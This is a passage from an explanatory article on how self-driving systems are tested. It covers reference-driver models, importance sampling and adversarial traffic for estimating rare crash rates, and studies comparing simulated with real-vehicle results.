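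Errors in either direction affect which systems pass. If the reference driver reacts too late, the benchmark treats crashes as unavoidable when a careful person would have avoided them. An unavoidable crash can look preventable if the reference driver brakes at every slight movement in the next lane, and a good system can then fail.

### From NIEON to ReD

Waymo built its own reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), to represent someone who is sober, awake and always looking at the danger. Every real driver looks away at times, so Waymo describes NIEON as a standard that no human meets consistently.

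NIEON's reaction time is measured from the moment another road user does something surprising, and it is shorter when the danger develops faster. A separate part of the model then determines how it brakes or swerves.

In June 2026, Waymo and Delft University of Technology published a fuller model in the journal *Nature Communications*. Waymo calls it ReD, for Reference Driver. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, based it on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to avoid surprising and unwanted outcomes. The model repeats this cycle:

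1. It estimates where the other vehicle is from how large it looks and how quickly it appears to grow. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed. At a given closing speed, a car looks as if it is growing about four times faster at 25 metres than at 50, so the model notices distant braking later.
2. It imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those in which the other driver obeys the rules. If that driver is already breaking them, the model gives more weight to further violations.
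3. It checks its current plan against these paths. The worse the likely outcome, the more "surprise" it adds to a running total.
4. While the total is below a threshold, it keeps its plan and extends it by one step. When the total reaches the threshold, it generates a limited number of new plans and picks the best.
5. It carries out the first action of the plan, allowing 0.2 seconds for a foot to move between pedals, and starts again.

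The model compares plans by their *expected free energy*, a score that is lower when a plan is likely to lead to preferred outcomes and to provide useful information. The preferred outcomes are keeping its speed, staying in its lane, avoiding harsh control, keeping a safe distance and, most importantly, avoiding a collision or at least reducing the impact speed.

In one simulation, two cars drove at 54 km/h, 1.5 seconds apart, and the front car braked hard. The model detected the braking after 0.6 seconds and took another 0.6 seconds to build up enough surprise to change its plan. With 0.2 seconds added for foot movement, the rear car began to slow down after 1.4 seconds.

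The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human data from two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the lane. They then tested it without further adjustment on a third situation, in which a car turned out of a side road without giving way. Its typical reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. This is good evidence that the model can handle a new situation, although there were only 26 human responses for each version of the test.

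ReD also reproduces human failures. When an oncoming car headed straight for the driver at a shallow angle, most people in the simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. Having it evaluate ten times as many plans reduced this to 52%. Reproducing human failures makes ReD a better model of people, but may make it less suitable as a standard. Waymo presents it as a careful and competent driver, but the experiments tested how closely it matched ordinary volunteers. If a driverless car could avoid a crash that most people cannot, a regulator may reasonably want it to do so.

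The published model is also limited to one other vehicle at a time, which does not react to it, and it leaves out darkness and bad weather. Schumann and colleagues say it needs further work on how people perceive sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

Waymo's best-known comparison with a reference driver uses the older model, NIEON. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used simulation to rebuild fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a driverless service. They put Waymo's system in the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's sudden mistake. They left out crashes in which that driver was hit from behind.

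They then selected the 16 cases in which Waymo's system still ended up in a conflict, meaning it would crash unless it took evasive action. NIEON took over in those conflicts, with the same approach as Waymo's system.

| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Measuring injury risk shows reductions in severity that a collision count would miss. NIEON failed to prevent six collisions but made five of them less severe. With Waymo's system, 7% of the injury risk remained, compared with 16% for NIEON.

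The sample is small, and the difference in collisions prevented is two crashes. Waymo had already published the paper's percentages in 2022, for the software it was using then, so they do not describe the current system.

The design tests only how well a system escapes from a conflict. NIEON enters each conflict the same way Waymo's system did, so it benefits if that system slowed down early. The comparison also gives Waymo's system no credit for the conflicts it avoided. But it would not penalise a system for getting into conflicts that a careful person would have avoided, as long as it then reacted well. It also cannot reveal crashes that the automated system itself would start, because somebody else made the first mistake in every case.

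### When a company sets its own standard

Waymo's researchers wrote the SAE study. The company also developed NIEON, chose the cases and ran its own private software in the simulation. Waymo therefore had a great deal of influence over the results, although this does not make them wrong.

A small change in the reference driver's delay before braking can change whether a crash counts as preventable. Suppose a car is closing on another at 10 metres per second and can brake at 7.6 metres per second squared. Ignoring the time it takes for the brakes to reach full force, a reference driver with a delay of 1.15 seconds needs a gap of 18 metres to avoid a collision, and one with a delay of 0.65 seconds needs 13. If the gap is 15 metres, a crash counts as unpreventable under the longer delay and as a failure under the shorter one. A company that sets the delay therefore also decides which of its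 own crashes count as failures.

The choice of scenarios raises the same concern. Waymo draws its wider test set from its own driving, police records, dashcam videos and its engineers' knowledge of the service area. It stages many scenarios on a closed track, then varies the speeds and positions in simulation. This lets it add local hazards, such as a pedestrian who breaks out of a crowd in San Francisco. The company says its system matches or outperforms NIEON overall, but its public summary gives no figures for individual scenarios, so outsiders cannot check for a weakness like the one LAV had with U-turns.

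To Waymo's credit, it chose an always-attentive driver as its standard, which is more demanding than the average motorist. It has published its methods and released research code for ReD under a licence for non-commercial use. Three of the seven researchers behind ReD work at Delft. Waymo is also working with regulators and SAE towards a shared standard.

A benchmark would be more convincing if an independent body set the reference driver and the pass mark in advance, checked the driver model against human crashes and near-crashes, and kept some test scenarios secret from the company. Official adoption alone would not be enough. A carmakers' association supplied one of the two models in UN Regulation 157, and Olleja and colleagues found no earlier published test of either model on crashes or near-crashes.

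## How can simulation measure failures that almost never happen?

Secret scenarios and an independent pass mark would make a benchmark fairer, but the number of scenarios would still limit how rare a failure it can detect. If a policy completes all 220 Bench2Drive routes without a collision, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3/220, or about 1.4% per route, on its collision rate.

Ordinary scores are uncertain too. TransFuser v6 succeeds on 86.8% of the routes. If those routes were a random sample of similar situations, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points in either direction.

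Safety targets are far stricter than 1.4%. Topan, Anand and colleagues write in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* that developers must show no more than one fatal failure per 10 to 100 million hours of driving. They start from the rate for human drivers, about one death per 1 to 10 million hours depending on the region, and make it ten times stricter to allow for impaired drivers and other uncertainties. They say the right target is open to debate.

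### From routes to hours

The two figures have different units. Each Bench2Drive route contains a staged hazard, while most hours of real driving are uneventful. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how often such hazards arise on real roads.

Suppose a car meets one hazard every ten hours. A failure rate of 1.4% per hazard then means one failure about every 730 hours. To reach one failure in 10 million hours, the car could fail at no more than one hazard in a million, and showing this would take 3 million runs without a failure. Repeating the same 220 routes would not be enough, because each run has to be a new example of the hazards the car will meet. The two failure rates are also not directly comparable, because Bench2Drive counts every collision and the Halos target counts deaths.

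The examples must also occur in realistic proportions. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator for safety tests, argues that predefined scenarios cannot produce a reliable crash rate because they do not meet this requirement. Topan and colleagues point out the same problem in recorded driving, where a dataset with too many motorway miles cannot support claims about urban intersections.

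A narrower claim needs less simulation. For example, a developer might claim that its system has at most one serious conflict at intersections per 20,000 hours of driving. Supporting that claim takes about 60,000 hours of driving without such a conflict, but the developer has to simulate only the intersections in those hours.

### Making danger common and correcting for it

The most direct method is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes. The precision depends mainly on the number of crashes. With c crashes, the 90% relative margin of error is about 1.645/√c, so it takes about 30 crashes to measure a rate to within 30%. If a car crashes once in 6.3 million short drives, the tester must simulate about 190 million drives.

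*Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more common in the test, then gives each one less weight in the result:

crash probability ≈ (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / n

wᵢ = probability of situation i in real traffic / its probability in the test

Here, cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it does not.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters. The policy crashes in 10% of those cases and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is one in 100,000 encounters. A tester makes the cut-in happen in half of 1,000 runs. Each run with a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and about 50 of these runs end in a crash. The estimate is:

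50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001

This is the correct rate, one in 100,000. It would take about 5 million encounters in ordinary traffic to see 50 crashes.

The method works less well when a policy fails where the tester did not expect it to. Suppose the policy also crashes in one of every 50,000 encounters without a cut-in, which makes its true crash rate three in 100,000. The test has about 500 such encounters, so there is a 99% chance that none of them ends in a crash and the estimate stays at one in 100,000. If one of them does end in a crash, that crash has a weight of almost 2, and the estimate jumps to about 200 in 100,000. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is correct when averaged over many repetitions of the test, but a single test would almost certainly give the wrong answer.

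Weighting also works less well for long drives, because a drive's weight is the product of the probability ratios for every decision the tester made more or less likely. If the tester changes many decisions by many vehicles, the weights vary so much that a few runs can dominate the estimate. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, therefore kept the traffic natural most of the time and made only occasional dangerous changes.

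### Traffic trained to cause trouble

The 2021 method used hand-written rules to determine when to make those changes. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rules with a trained neural network.

Ten times a second, each simulated driver chooses whether to accelerate, brake or change lanes, with probabilities based on recordings of human drivers. The software looks for the vehicle and manoeuvre most likely to cause a crash with the ego vehicle. The network sets the probability of that manoeuvre, from 0.1% to 99.9%, while all the other vehicles drive naturally. Because the software knows both the natural probability and the new one, it can calculate the weight.

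The training reward is higher for traffic that makes the estimate more precise. Most moments in traffic are irrelevant to crashes, so the researchers trained the network only on critical ones. In their basic experiment, this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

Maximising the number of crashes would have been the wrong goal. Even with the right reward, one version of the training produced traffic that gave too low an estimate of the crash rate. In that version, the network's own choices determined which situations it learned from, so training could miss a kind of crash and never correct the gap. Collecting the training data with a fixed rule instead solved this.

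The method was checked on a simulated two-lane motorway, where each test was a 400-metre drive. In 234 million tests with natural traffic, the vehicle being tested crashed 1.58 times per 10 million tests. With the trained traffic, it crashed in about one test in 310, roughly 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the trained traffic gave the same crash rate as natural traffic, within the precision of the test. The types of crash, the speed differences at impact and the near misses also matched.

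The table shows how many tests it took to measure the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
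| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

These counts leave out the driving needed to train the traffic, which ran on a cluster with 500 processor cores. But developers can reuse the trained traffic. When the researchers tested a different driving model without retraining the network, testing was still about 1,000 times faster than in natural traffic.

For the track tests, the researchers used a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The car sent its position to the simulator by radio and received the positions of the virtual vehicles, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The software also drew these vehicles into the image from the car's front camera. The car could therefore collide with virtual vehicles without hitting anything real, while its own brakes, steering and tyres determined how it moved.

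The track speed-ups are much larger than those in simulation because they come from an easier problem. Feng and colleagues used a simplified traffic model on the tracks, since the realistic one would still have required around 10,000 laps. The simulation speed-up of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 times is therefore a better guide to how much the method can speed up testing in realistic traffic. The track crash rates also do not measure how often Autoware would crash on public roads.

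Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that the average estimate matches the crash rate in their simulated natural traffic. An estimate can be unbiased in this sense even if that traffic doesn't match real roads.

### A crash rate for Autoware

The same group has since applied the method to a newer version of Autoware. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that it would crash about once every 330 miles in a simulated copy of the Mcity test site in Michigan. That is about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. Importance sampling is hardly necessary for a system this unsafe, since 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would produce about 30 crashes. The method is more useful for systems close to human performance.

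The test also revealed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault nobody had been looking for. The researchers reported it to the developers, who fixed it.

To support the traffic model, Liu and colleagues compared its crash rate with police data. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, and real drivers in Michigan crashed 3.00 times. Much of this agreement comes from how the researchers built the model. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that the recordings contain too few crashes to learn from, so the researchers made each simulated driver occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle. They then adjusted the probabilities of such errors until the simulated crashes matched the crash statistics. The match shows that this adjustment worked, but not that the simulated drivers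 make the same mistakes as real drivers for the same reasons, or that they would respond realistically to an automated car.

### Searching for failures

Developers often want to find a failure so that they can fix it, even if they don't know how common it is. In an *adversarial scenario search*, a program changes the traffic, the weather or the sensor data until the policy fails. Feng and colleagues ran such a search alongside their main experiment, in which a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and received a reward for every crash. In one case, three vehicles boxed in the ego vehicle and caused a collision, something real drivers would hardly ever do together.

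*Adaptive stress testing* is designed to avoid such far-fetched failures. It uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that disturbs the system a little at each step. The agent loses points if no collision occurs, but fewer if the vehicles come close. It also loses points for unlikely disturbances, so it learns to look for the most probable way to cause a crash.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In each simulated run, a vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of where that vehicle was. The paper also tested diffusion-based failure sampling, in which a generative model produces patterns of errors and is repeatedly retrained on the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together.

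| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

By the 3/n rule, the 2,000 clean runs show that random errors of this kind cause a collision in at most about 0.15% of cut-ins. The 94.6% measures how good the agent became at causing collisions. None of these percentages is the truck's collision rate. To turn the 94.6% into one, the researchers would need to weight every run by how likely its errors were, as in importance sampling, and make sure the search covered all the important ways to fail.

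Adaptive stress testing tends to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. The diffusion method found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and resulted from errors that were much more likely to occur. Even a perfect sample of failures would show only which kinds are most common, not how often the truck fails.

The random errors were also an assumption, not measurements of the truck's sensors. Warner and colleagues chose errors meant to be at least as large as those of a sensor that met its specification, typically about 2 metres along the road for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. The resulting collisions are useful for finding weaknesses. Of the nine found by the diffusion method, five were planning failures, and in the other four the truck could not have braked hard enough.

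Some methods search for failures and estimate their frequency at the same time. *Subset simulation* divides a rare event into a series of more common ones, such as coming within ten metres of another car, then within three, then within one. At each stage, the software starts from the most dangerous runs so far and creates similar ones. If one run in ten reaches each new stage, six stages are enough to estimate a probability of one in a million. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of test methods that included discussions with industry practitioners, reports that some companies already use similar techniques. The practitioners warned that these techniques work poorly when a scenario has many variables.

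### Using a few real drives to correct many simulated ones

Developers can also combine simulation with road tests. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with *control variates*, a statistical method that uses a cheap measurement to make an expensive one more precise. They run each real test again in simulation, then add many more simulated tests:

estimate = R − β × (S − S′)

R is the average result of the real tests, S is the average simulated result for the same tests, and S′ is the average for the additional simulated tests. β depends on how much the real result typically changes when the simulated one does.

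Suppose a car's closest distance to another vehicle averages 8 metres over ten real drives. The simulator gives an average of 7.5 metres for the same ten drives and 7 metres for thousands of others, so the ten real drives were probably a little easier than usual. If β is 1, the corrected estimate is 8 − (7.5 − 7), or 7.5 metres. The simulator's distances were half a metre too short in the ten drives, but this does not affect the result if the error is about the same in the other drives.

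The benefit depends on how closely the simulated and real results agree. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = (V/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

V is the variance of the individual real results, n is the number of real tests, k is the number of additional simulated tests, and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Without simulation, the variance of the estimate would be V/n.

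If ρ² is 0.57, adding k simulated tests to n real ones reduces the variance by a fraction 0.57 × k/(k + n). The reduction is 28.5% with as many additional simulated tests as real ones, and about 51% with nine times as many. It always stays below 57%, because k/(k + n) is always less than 1. At that limit, 100 real tests combined with simulation would give an estimate about as precise as 233 real tests alone. Reducing the variance further would require a more realistic simulator or more real tests.

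In the on-road experiment, Luo and colleagues ran the same driving policy on real roads and in an internal simulator based on neural reconstruction. They combined 138 real drives through intersections with 781 additional simulated ones, and 75 real drives on curved roads with 423 simulated ones. They measured the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the centre of the lane. Real and simulated results had a correlation above 0.9 for both metrics, and adding the simulated drives reduced the variance of the estimates by 69.5% to 82.9%. For the closest distance at intersections, road tests alone would have needed 807 drives to match the precision achieved by combining 138 real drives with simulation.

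The correlation may have been so high partly because the simulator reconstructed the same drives with the same policy, so the simulated car probably stayed near the recorded path, where reconstructions are most accurate. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance hardly changed. A small network trained to predict the real result from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62. But the variance fell by only about 6%, because training the network used a quarter of the real tests.

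Sim2Val estimates averages, so it does not solve the problem of rare crashes. If none of the 138 real drives ends in a crash, the real crash results have no variation that simulated results could account for. A developer can use it to measure close approaches more precisely, but still needs evidence of how often they lead to crashes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an average can miss rare dangers. They also assume that the tests are a random sample of the conditions in which the car will drive, although developers often collect more data in difficult situations.

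### When the traffic model is wrong

To turn simulated crashes into a real crash rate, a tester has to know how often each traffic situation occurs on real roads. In the earlier example, the tester assumed that one encounter in 10,000 involved a dangerous cut-in. If the real figure is one in 1,000, the estimated crash rate is ten times too low, and running more simulations will not correct the error.

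*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether traffic models get rare behaviour right. Many models assume that drivers' deviations from their usual acceleration follow a bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. In recordings from the United States, Europe and China, deviations of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as the bell curve predicted.

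With the bell curve, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, although about 70 would be expected at the real rate of around two per million. Chen and colleagues then used a curve that makes extreme behaviour more likely, and the rate rose to 3.1 per million. They found no statistically significant difference from the real rate, but their test figures imply only about four simulated crashes. The experiment clearly shows that the bell curve is wrong, but with so few crashes it is much weaker evidence that the new curve is right.

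*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) argues that it is too difficult to collect data on how often every type of scenario occurs. It proposes instead measuring the share of all possible situations that is dangerous for the car. This measure can help compare two systems, but it gives the same weight to a situation that arises every day and one that arises once a century.

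### When the simulator is wrong

A simulated crash rate is also correct only if the policy fails in the simulator when the real car would fail on the road. If the policy crashes in 10% of simulated cut-ins but the real car would crash in 20%, the estimate is half the true rate. Importance sampling reaches the same wrong estimate faster. Sim2Val can correct the error for the metrics it measures on the road, because each of its estimates includes data from real drives.

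Topan and colleagues recommend checking the simulator by replaying real drives with the same vehicle build, software and sensor inputs. Any difference between the simulated and real results measures the simulator's error, and they want developers to repeat the check whenever the simulator or the driving software changes. But as with checks on world models, the recordings contain very few of the failures these methods are meant to count.

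## How well do simulated results match real vehicles?

Running the same test in a simulator and on a real vehicle can expose two kinds of error in the simulated result. The policy may pass only in simulation, and this false confidence can leave a dangerous fault in the car. The policy may also fail in simulation but pass on the real vehicle. After such a false alarm, engineers look for a fault that exists only in the simulator.

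A simulated test can pass a dangerous driving policy or fail a good one, and developers can reduce one error by allowing more of the other. If a simulated car has to stay 3 metres away from every pedestrian instead of 1 metre, fewer dangerous policies will pass, but more good ones will fail. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how often each error occurs and to state which one their method is meant to reduce.

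### Six parts of the reality gap

Many tests are only partly simulated. In the track tests by Feng and colleagues, for example, the car's brakes, steering and tyres were real but the traffic was virtual. Those tests could reveal a problem with the brakes, but not whether the virtual drivers behaved like real ones.

In their October 2026 review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues classify six components of each test separately. The table's last column shows how many studies compared their results with an entirely real version of each component, which could be a recording.

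| Component | Example of a difference from reality | Studies with a real reference |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario (road and weather) | A sloping street is flat in the simulator | 141 |
| Actors (other road users) | Virtual pedestrians never hesitate | 112 |
| Perception (sensor data) | The virtual camera has no glare | 112 |
| Localization (the car's estimate of its position) | The simulator supplies the exact position | 67 |
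| Actuation (steering, brakes and vehicle motion) | The virtual brakes respond instantly | 64 |
| Control (driving software and its computer) | The test computer is faster than the one in the car | 54 |

About 76% of the studies tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, while the rest only measured it. Eighty-four studies focused only on perception, and none focused on localization. Only eight tested a complete end-to-end driving system, the kind that Bench2Drive and NAVSIM rank.

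Making one part of a simulator more realistic does not necessarily make the test result more reliable. Better images may not change how the car drives, and a tiny timing error can still change the result of a close test. Suppose a simulated car brakes from 50 km/h at 7 metres per second squared and stops 1 metre short of a pedestrian. If the real brakes respond a tenth of a second later, the car travels another 1.4 metres before it starts to slow down, and hits the pedestrian at about 8 km/h. If the simulated car had stopped 10 metres short, the real car would still have stopped in time despite the same delay.

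Researchers need several kinds of measurement from the same tests to trace an error from one component to the test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted metrics into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies reported metrics from at least two families, and three reported all four. Even those studies may not have tested whether an error in one area caused an error in another.

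The review covers only peer-reviewed papers in English since 2018, so it leaves out comparisons that carmakers have not published. It mainly recommends new benchmarks that run each test both in simulation and with a real vehicle, and report how often the two results agree.

### A model car and its digital twin

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), an earlier study, comes close to that design, but it used a Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale electric car with a camera, on an 11-metre indoor track. The researchers also built a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the car and track with matching camera settings, steering angles and proportions. There was no traffic, and the car only had to stay on the track at up to 5 km/h.

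The researchers tested three neural networks that steer from camera images: NVIDIA's DAVE-2 from 2016, Chauffeur and Epoch. They trained one copy of each on simulated driving and another on real driving. With normal images, every copy completed 50 laps without leaving its track. Steering angles did not differ significantly between simulation and reality, but the cars' positions on the track did, and the physical car followed a more jagged path. Comparing only steering angles would therefore have made the simulator look more accurate than it was.

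Next, they degraded the camera images while the cars were driving, using 19 effects such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. Testing three networks this way took 285 tests, each with one lap in simulation and one on the physical track. A car failed if it left the track, even if it returned.

| | Passed on the physical track | Failed on the physical track |
|---|---|---|
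| Passed in simulation | 61 | 25 |
| Failed in simulation | about 18 | about 181 |

The lower row is calculated from the paper's totals, which vary by one or two between its tables. Overall pass rates were close, at about 30% in simulation and 28% on the track. But 25 of the 86 simulated passes (29%) were cases of false confidence, and about 9% of the simulated failures were false alarms.

Changes in brightness, contrast and colour caused some of the largest differences between simulated and physical results. DAVE-2 and Chauffeur together passed 13 of 30 tests with these changes in simulation, but only two on the physical track.

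The researchers also attacked the networks deliberately by adding a faint pattern to every image, calculated to make the car steer left or right. Of 32 attacks that made the simulated car fail, 10 did not work on the physical car. No attack did more harm on the physical car than in simulation. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the noise in real images disrupted the pattern. The simulator therefore underestimated the harm from blurred or darkened images and overestimated the harm from deliberate attacks, so a single correction factor would not have corrected both errors.

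Some of the disagreement may have causes other than the simulator. Each test ran only once in each setting, so chance could have changed some results. The simulated and physical cars also used separately trained copies of each network, and Codevilla and colleagues had found that copies trained in the same way can drive quite differently.

The study also tested using each network's uncertainty in simulation to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the physical track. Repeating only the tests with above-median uncertainty would have avoided 44 of the 86 physical tests, saving roughly 13 hours, but would have missed four of the 25 hidden failures. A simulator can therefore help plan physical tests even when some of its passes are wrong.

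Aich and colleagues also used small vehicles to test whether their uncertainty-weighted errors, computed on recorded driving, predict how well a policy drives. On short indoor courses with traffic lights and moving toys as obstacles, these errors were the best predictor, as they had been in CARLA. On a longer outdoor route with uneven paving and pedestrians, the plain average error predicted the driving score better.

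### A full-size car and a pedestrian dummy

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar comparison with a full-size car. The car, a Lincoln MKZ, ran Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, at a test site in California. The simulator contained a detailed copy of the site, made from laser scans and photographs.

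In the scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then walked on. The software varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so a pedestrian in front of the car at that distance was close to being hit.

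About 2% of the 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The researchers chose seven of the 1,294 runs to repeat on the track with a moving dummy.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 tests) | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases (3 tests) | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe (2 tests) | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was good at finding tests worth running. At a 2% failure rate, seven randomly chosen tests would probably have included no unsafe ones. The selected tests led to six unsafe runs, including one from a test that had looked safe. One of the other five was a collision with the dummy.

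The result is weaker evidence that a simulated pass can be trusted. One unsafe run in 15 is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 28%, even assuming the runs were independent. In the unsafe run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

On the track, the closest distance also varied, from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five runs of the same test, partly because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. If a single simulated run differs from a single track run, the cause may be variation on the track rather than an error in the simulator.

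To separate the effect of the dummy's timing from other causes of the mismatch, Fremont and colleagues took its actual timing from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They compared the car's paths using a measure that combines differences in position (in metres) and timing (in seconds). The simulated paths differed from the real one by an average of 0.9 to 1.4, but from one another by only 0.2 to 0.4. Most of the difference therefore remained after they corrected the dummy's timing.

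Several of the six components could have contributed to the differences between the simulated and real tests. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not correctly model the effect of a slight slope. The simulated lidar could also have produced fewer points than the real one, and satellite positioning errors could have changed where the real car started. Apollo also ran on different computers in the two settings.

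The unsafe track runs also had different causes. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it switched between giving way and trying to pass first. A planning test with perfect information about the pedestrian could have exposed this switching, but not the missed detection.

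Apollo and the simulator in this study date from 2019 and 2020, and newer simulators can reproduce real streets more closely. In Sim2Val's on-road experiment in 2025, real and simulated measurements had a correlation above 0.9. But those measurements came mostly from ordinary drives near a recorded path. Fremont and colleagues chose cases on both sides of the line between safe and unsafe, where a small error is most likely to change the result.

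### When two simulators disagree

Physical tests take a lot of work. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up the scenario, and another half day for around 25 runs. Checking a simulator by repeating a test in a second one takes less work, and if the results differ, at least one of the simulators is wrong.

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) ran the same version of PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The scene was as simple as possible, with a car on a straight road and a pedestrian crossing from the right. In each simulator, a search program varied the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, as well as the pedestrian's position and direction, to find collisions and near misses.

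The search found dangerous cases in both simulators, but the two sets of results led to different conclusions about when PeVi fails. The only consistent finding was that PeVi was likely to miss pedestrians when the car travelled faster than 72 km/h. When the researchers copied dangerous cases from one simulator to the other, the cars and pedestrians moved differently and PeVi did not always fail in the same cases. An engineer with only one of the simulators could have spent time fixing a weakness that did not appear in the other.

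The connection between the simulator and the driving software can also affect test results. About a fifth of Pro-SiVIC's messages never reached PeVi because the program running PeVi was too slow to receive them. Borg and colleagues repeated each Pro-SiVIC test 20 times and used the most common result, which they found was enough to remove the effect of the lost messages.

Later researchers used several simulators to filter out false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes MultiSim, which searches for lane-keeping failures that do not depend on which simulator is used. On average, 70% of the failures it found were of this kind, compared with 47% when the search used a single simulator. More than half of the failures found with a single simulator were probably caused by the simulator itself.

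*Two is Better Than One* (2023) combines the results of two general-purpose simulators and gives priority to failures that occur in both. The combination predicted a lane-keeping system's failures better than either simulator did alone. But those failures occurred in a third simulation, a digital twin of a small car, so the experiment does not show how well the method predicts failures on a physical vehicle.

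Two simulators can also agree because they have the same flaw. If neither models the longer braking distance on a wet road, a car that would hit a pedestrian in reality will stop in time in both. A second simulator can therefore expose some false alarms, but it is less useful for catching crashes that the first one misses.

### The right order and the wrong failure rate

Researchers who test several policies both in simulation and in reality can summarise the match with a correlation, usually the Pearson correlation. It is 1 when the simulated and real results lie on a straight line with an upward slope, even if the simulated results differ from the real ones.

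Robotics researchers also use *mean maximum rank violation*, which measures how serious a simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, they find the other policies that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, and take the largest difference in real success rate between it and any of them, or zero if there are none. They then average these values over all policies. The measure therefore rises much more when a simulator swaps a good policy with a bad one than when it swaps two nearly equal ones.

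*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to robot arms that handle objects, using software that builds a simulated scene from a single video. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, the average correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.911, and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.018, or just under two percentage points. The correlation for an earlier system, PolaRiS, was more than 0.59 lower, so the match depends heavily on how the simulator is built. These figures do not carry over to cars, which must deal with other road users at much higher speeds.

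Neither measure shows whether the simulated failure rate is correct. Suppose three driving policies have the following numbers of collisions per 1,000 test scenarios:

| | Real car | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| Policy B | 20 | 2 | 14 |
| Policy C | 40 | 4 | 38 |
| Correlation with the real car | – | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | – | 0 | 0.0067 |

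Simulator 1 has perfect scores on both measures, but its collision rates are ten times too low. Simulator 2 puts A and B in the wrong order. Their real collision rates differ by 0.01, so its rank violation is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0)/3, or about 0.0067.

A company that wants to choose the best policy should use Simulator 1, which correctly ranks A first. But if a regulator allows at most five collisions per 1,000 scenarios, all three policies should fail, and Simulator 1 would pass them all. Simulator 2 would correctly reject all three, even though it ranks the wrong policy first.

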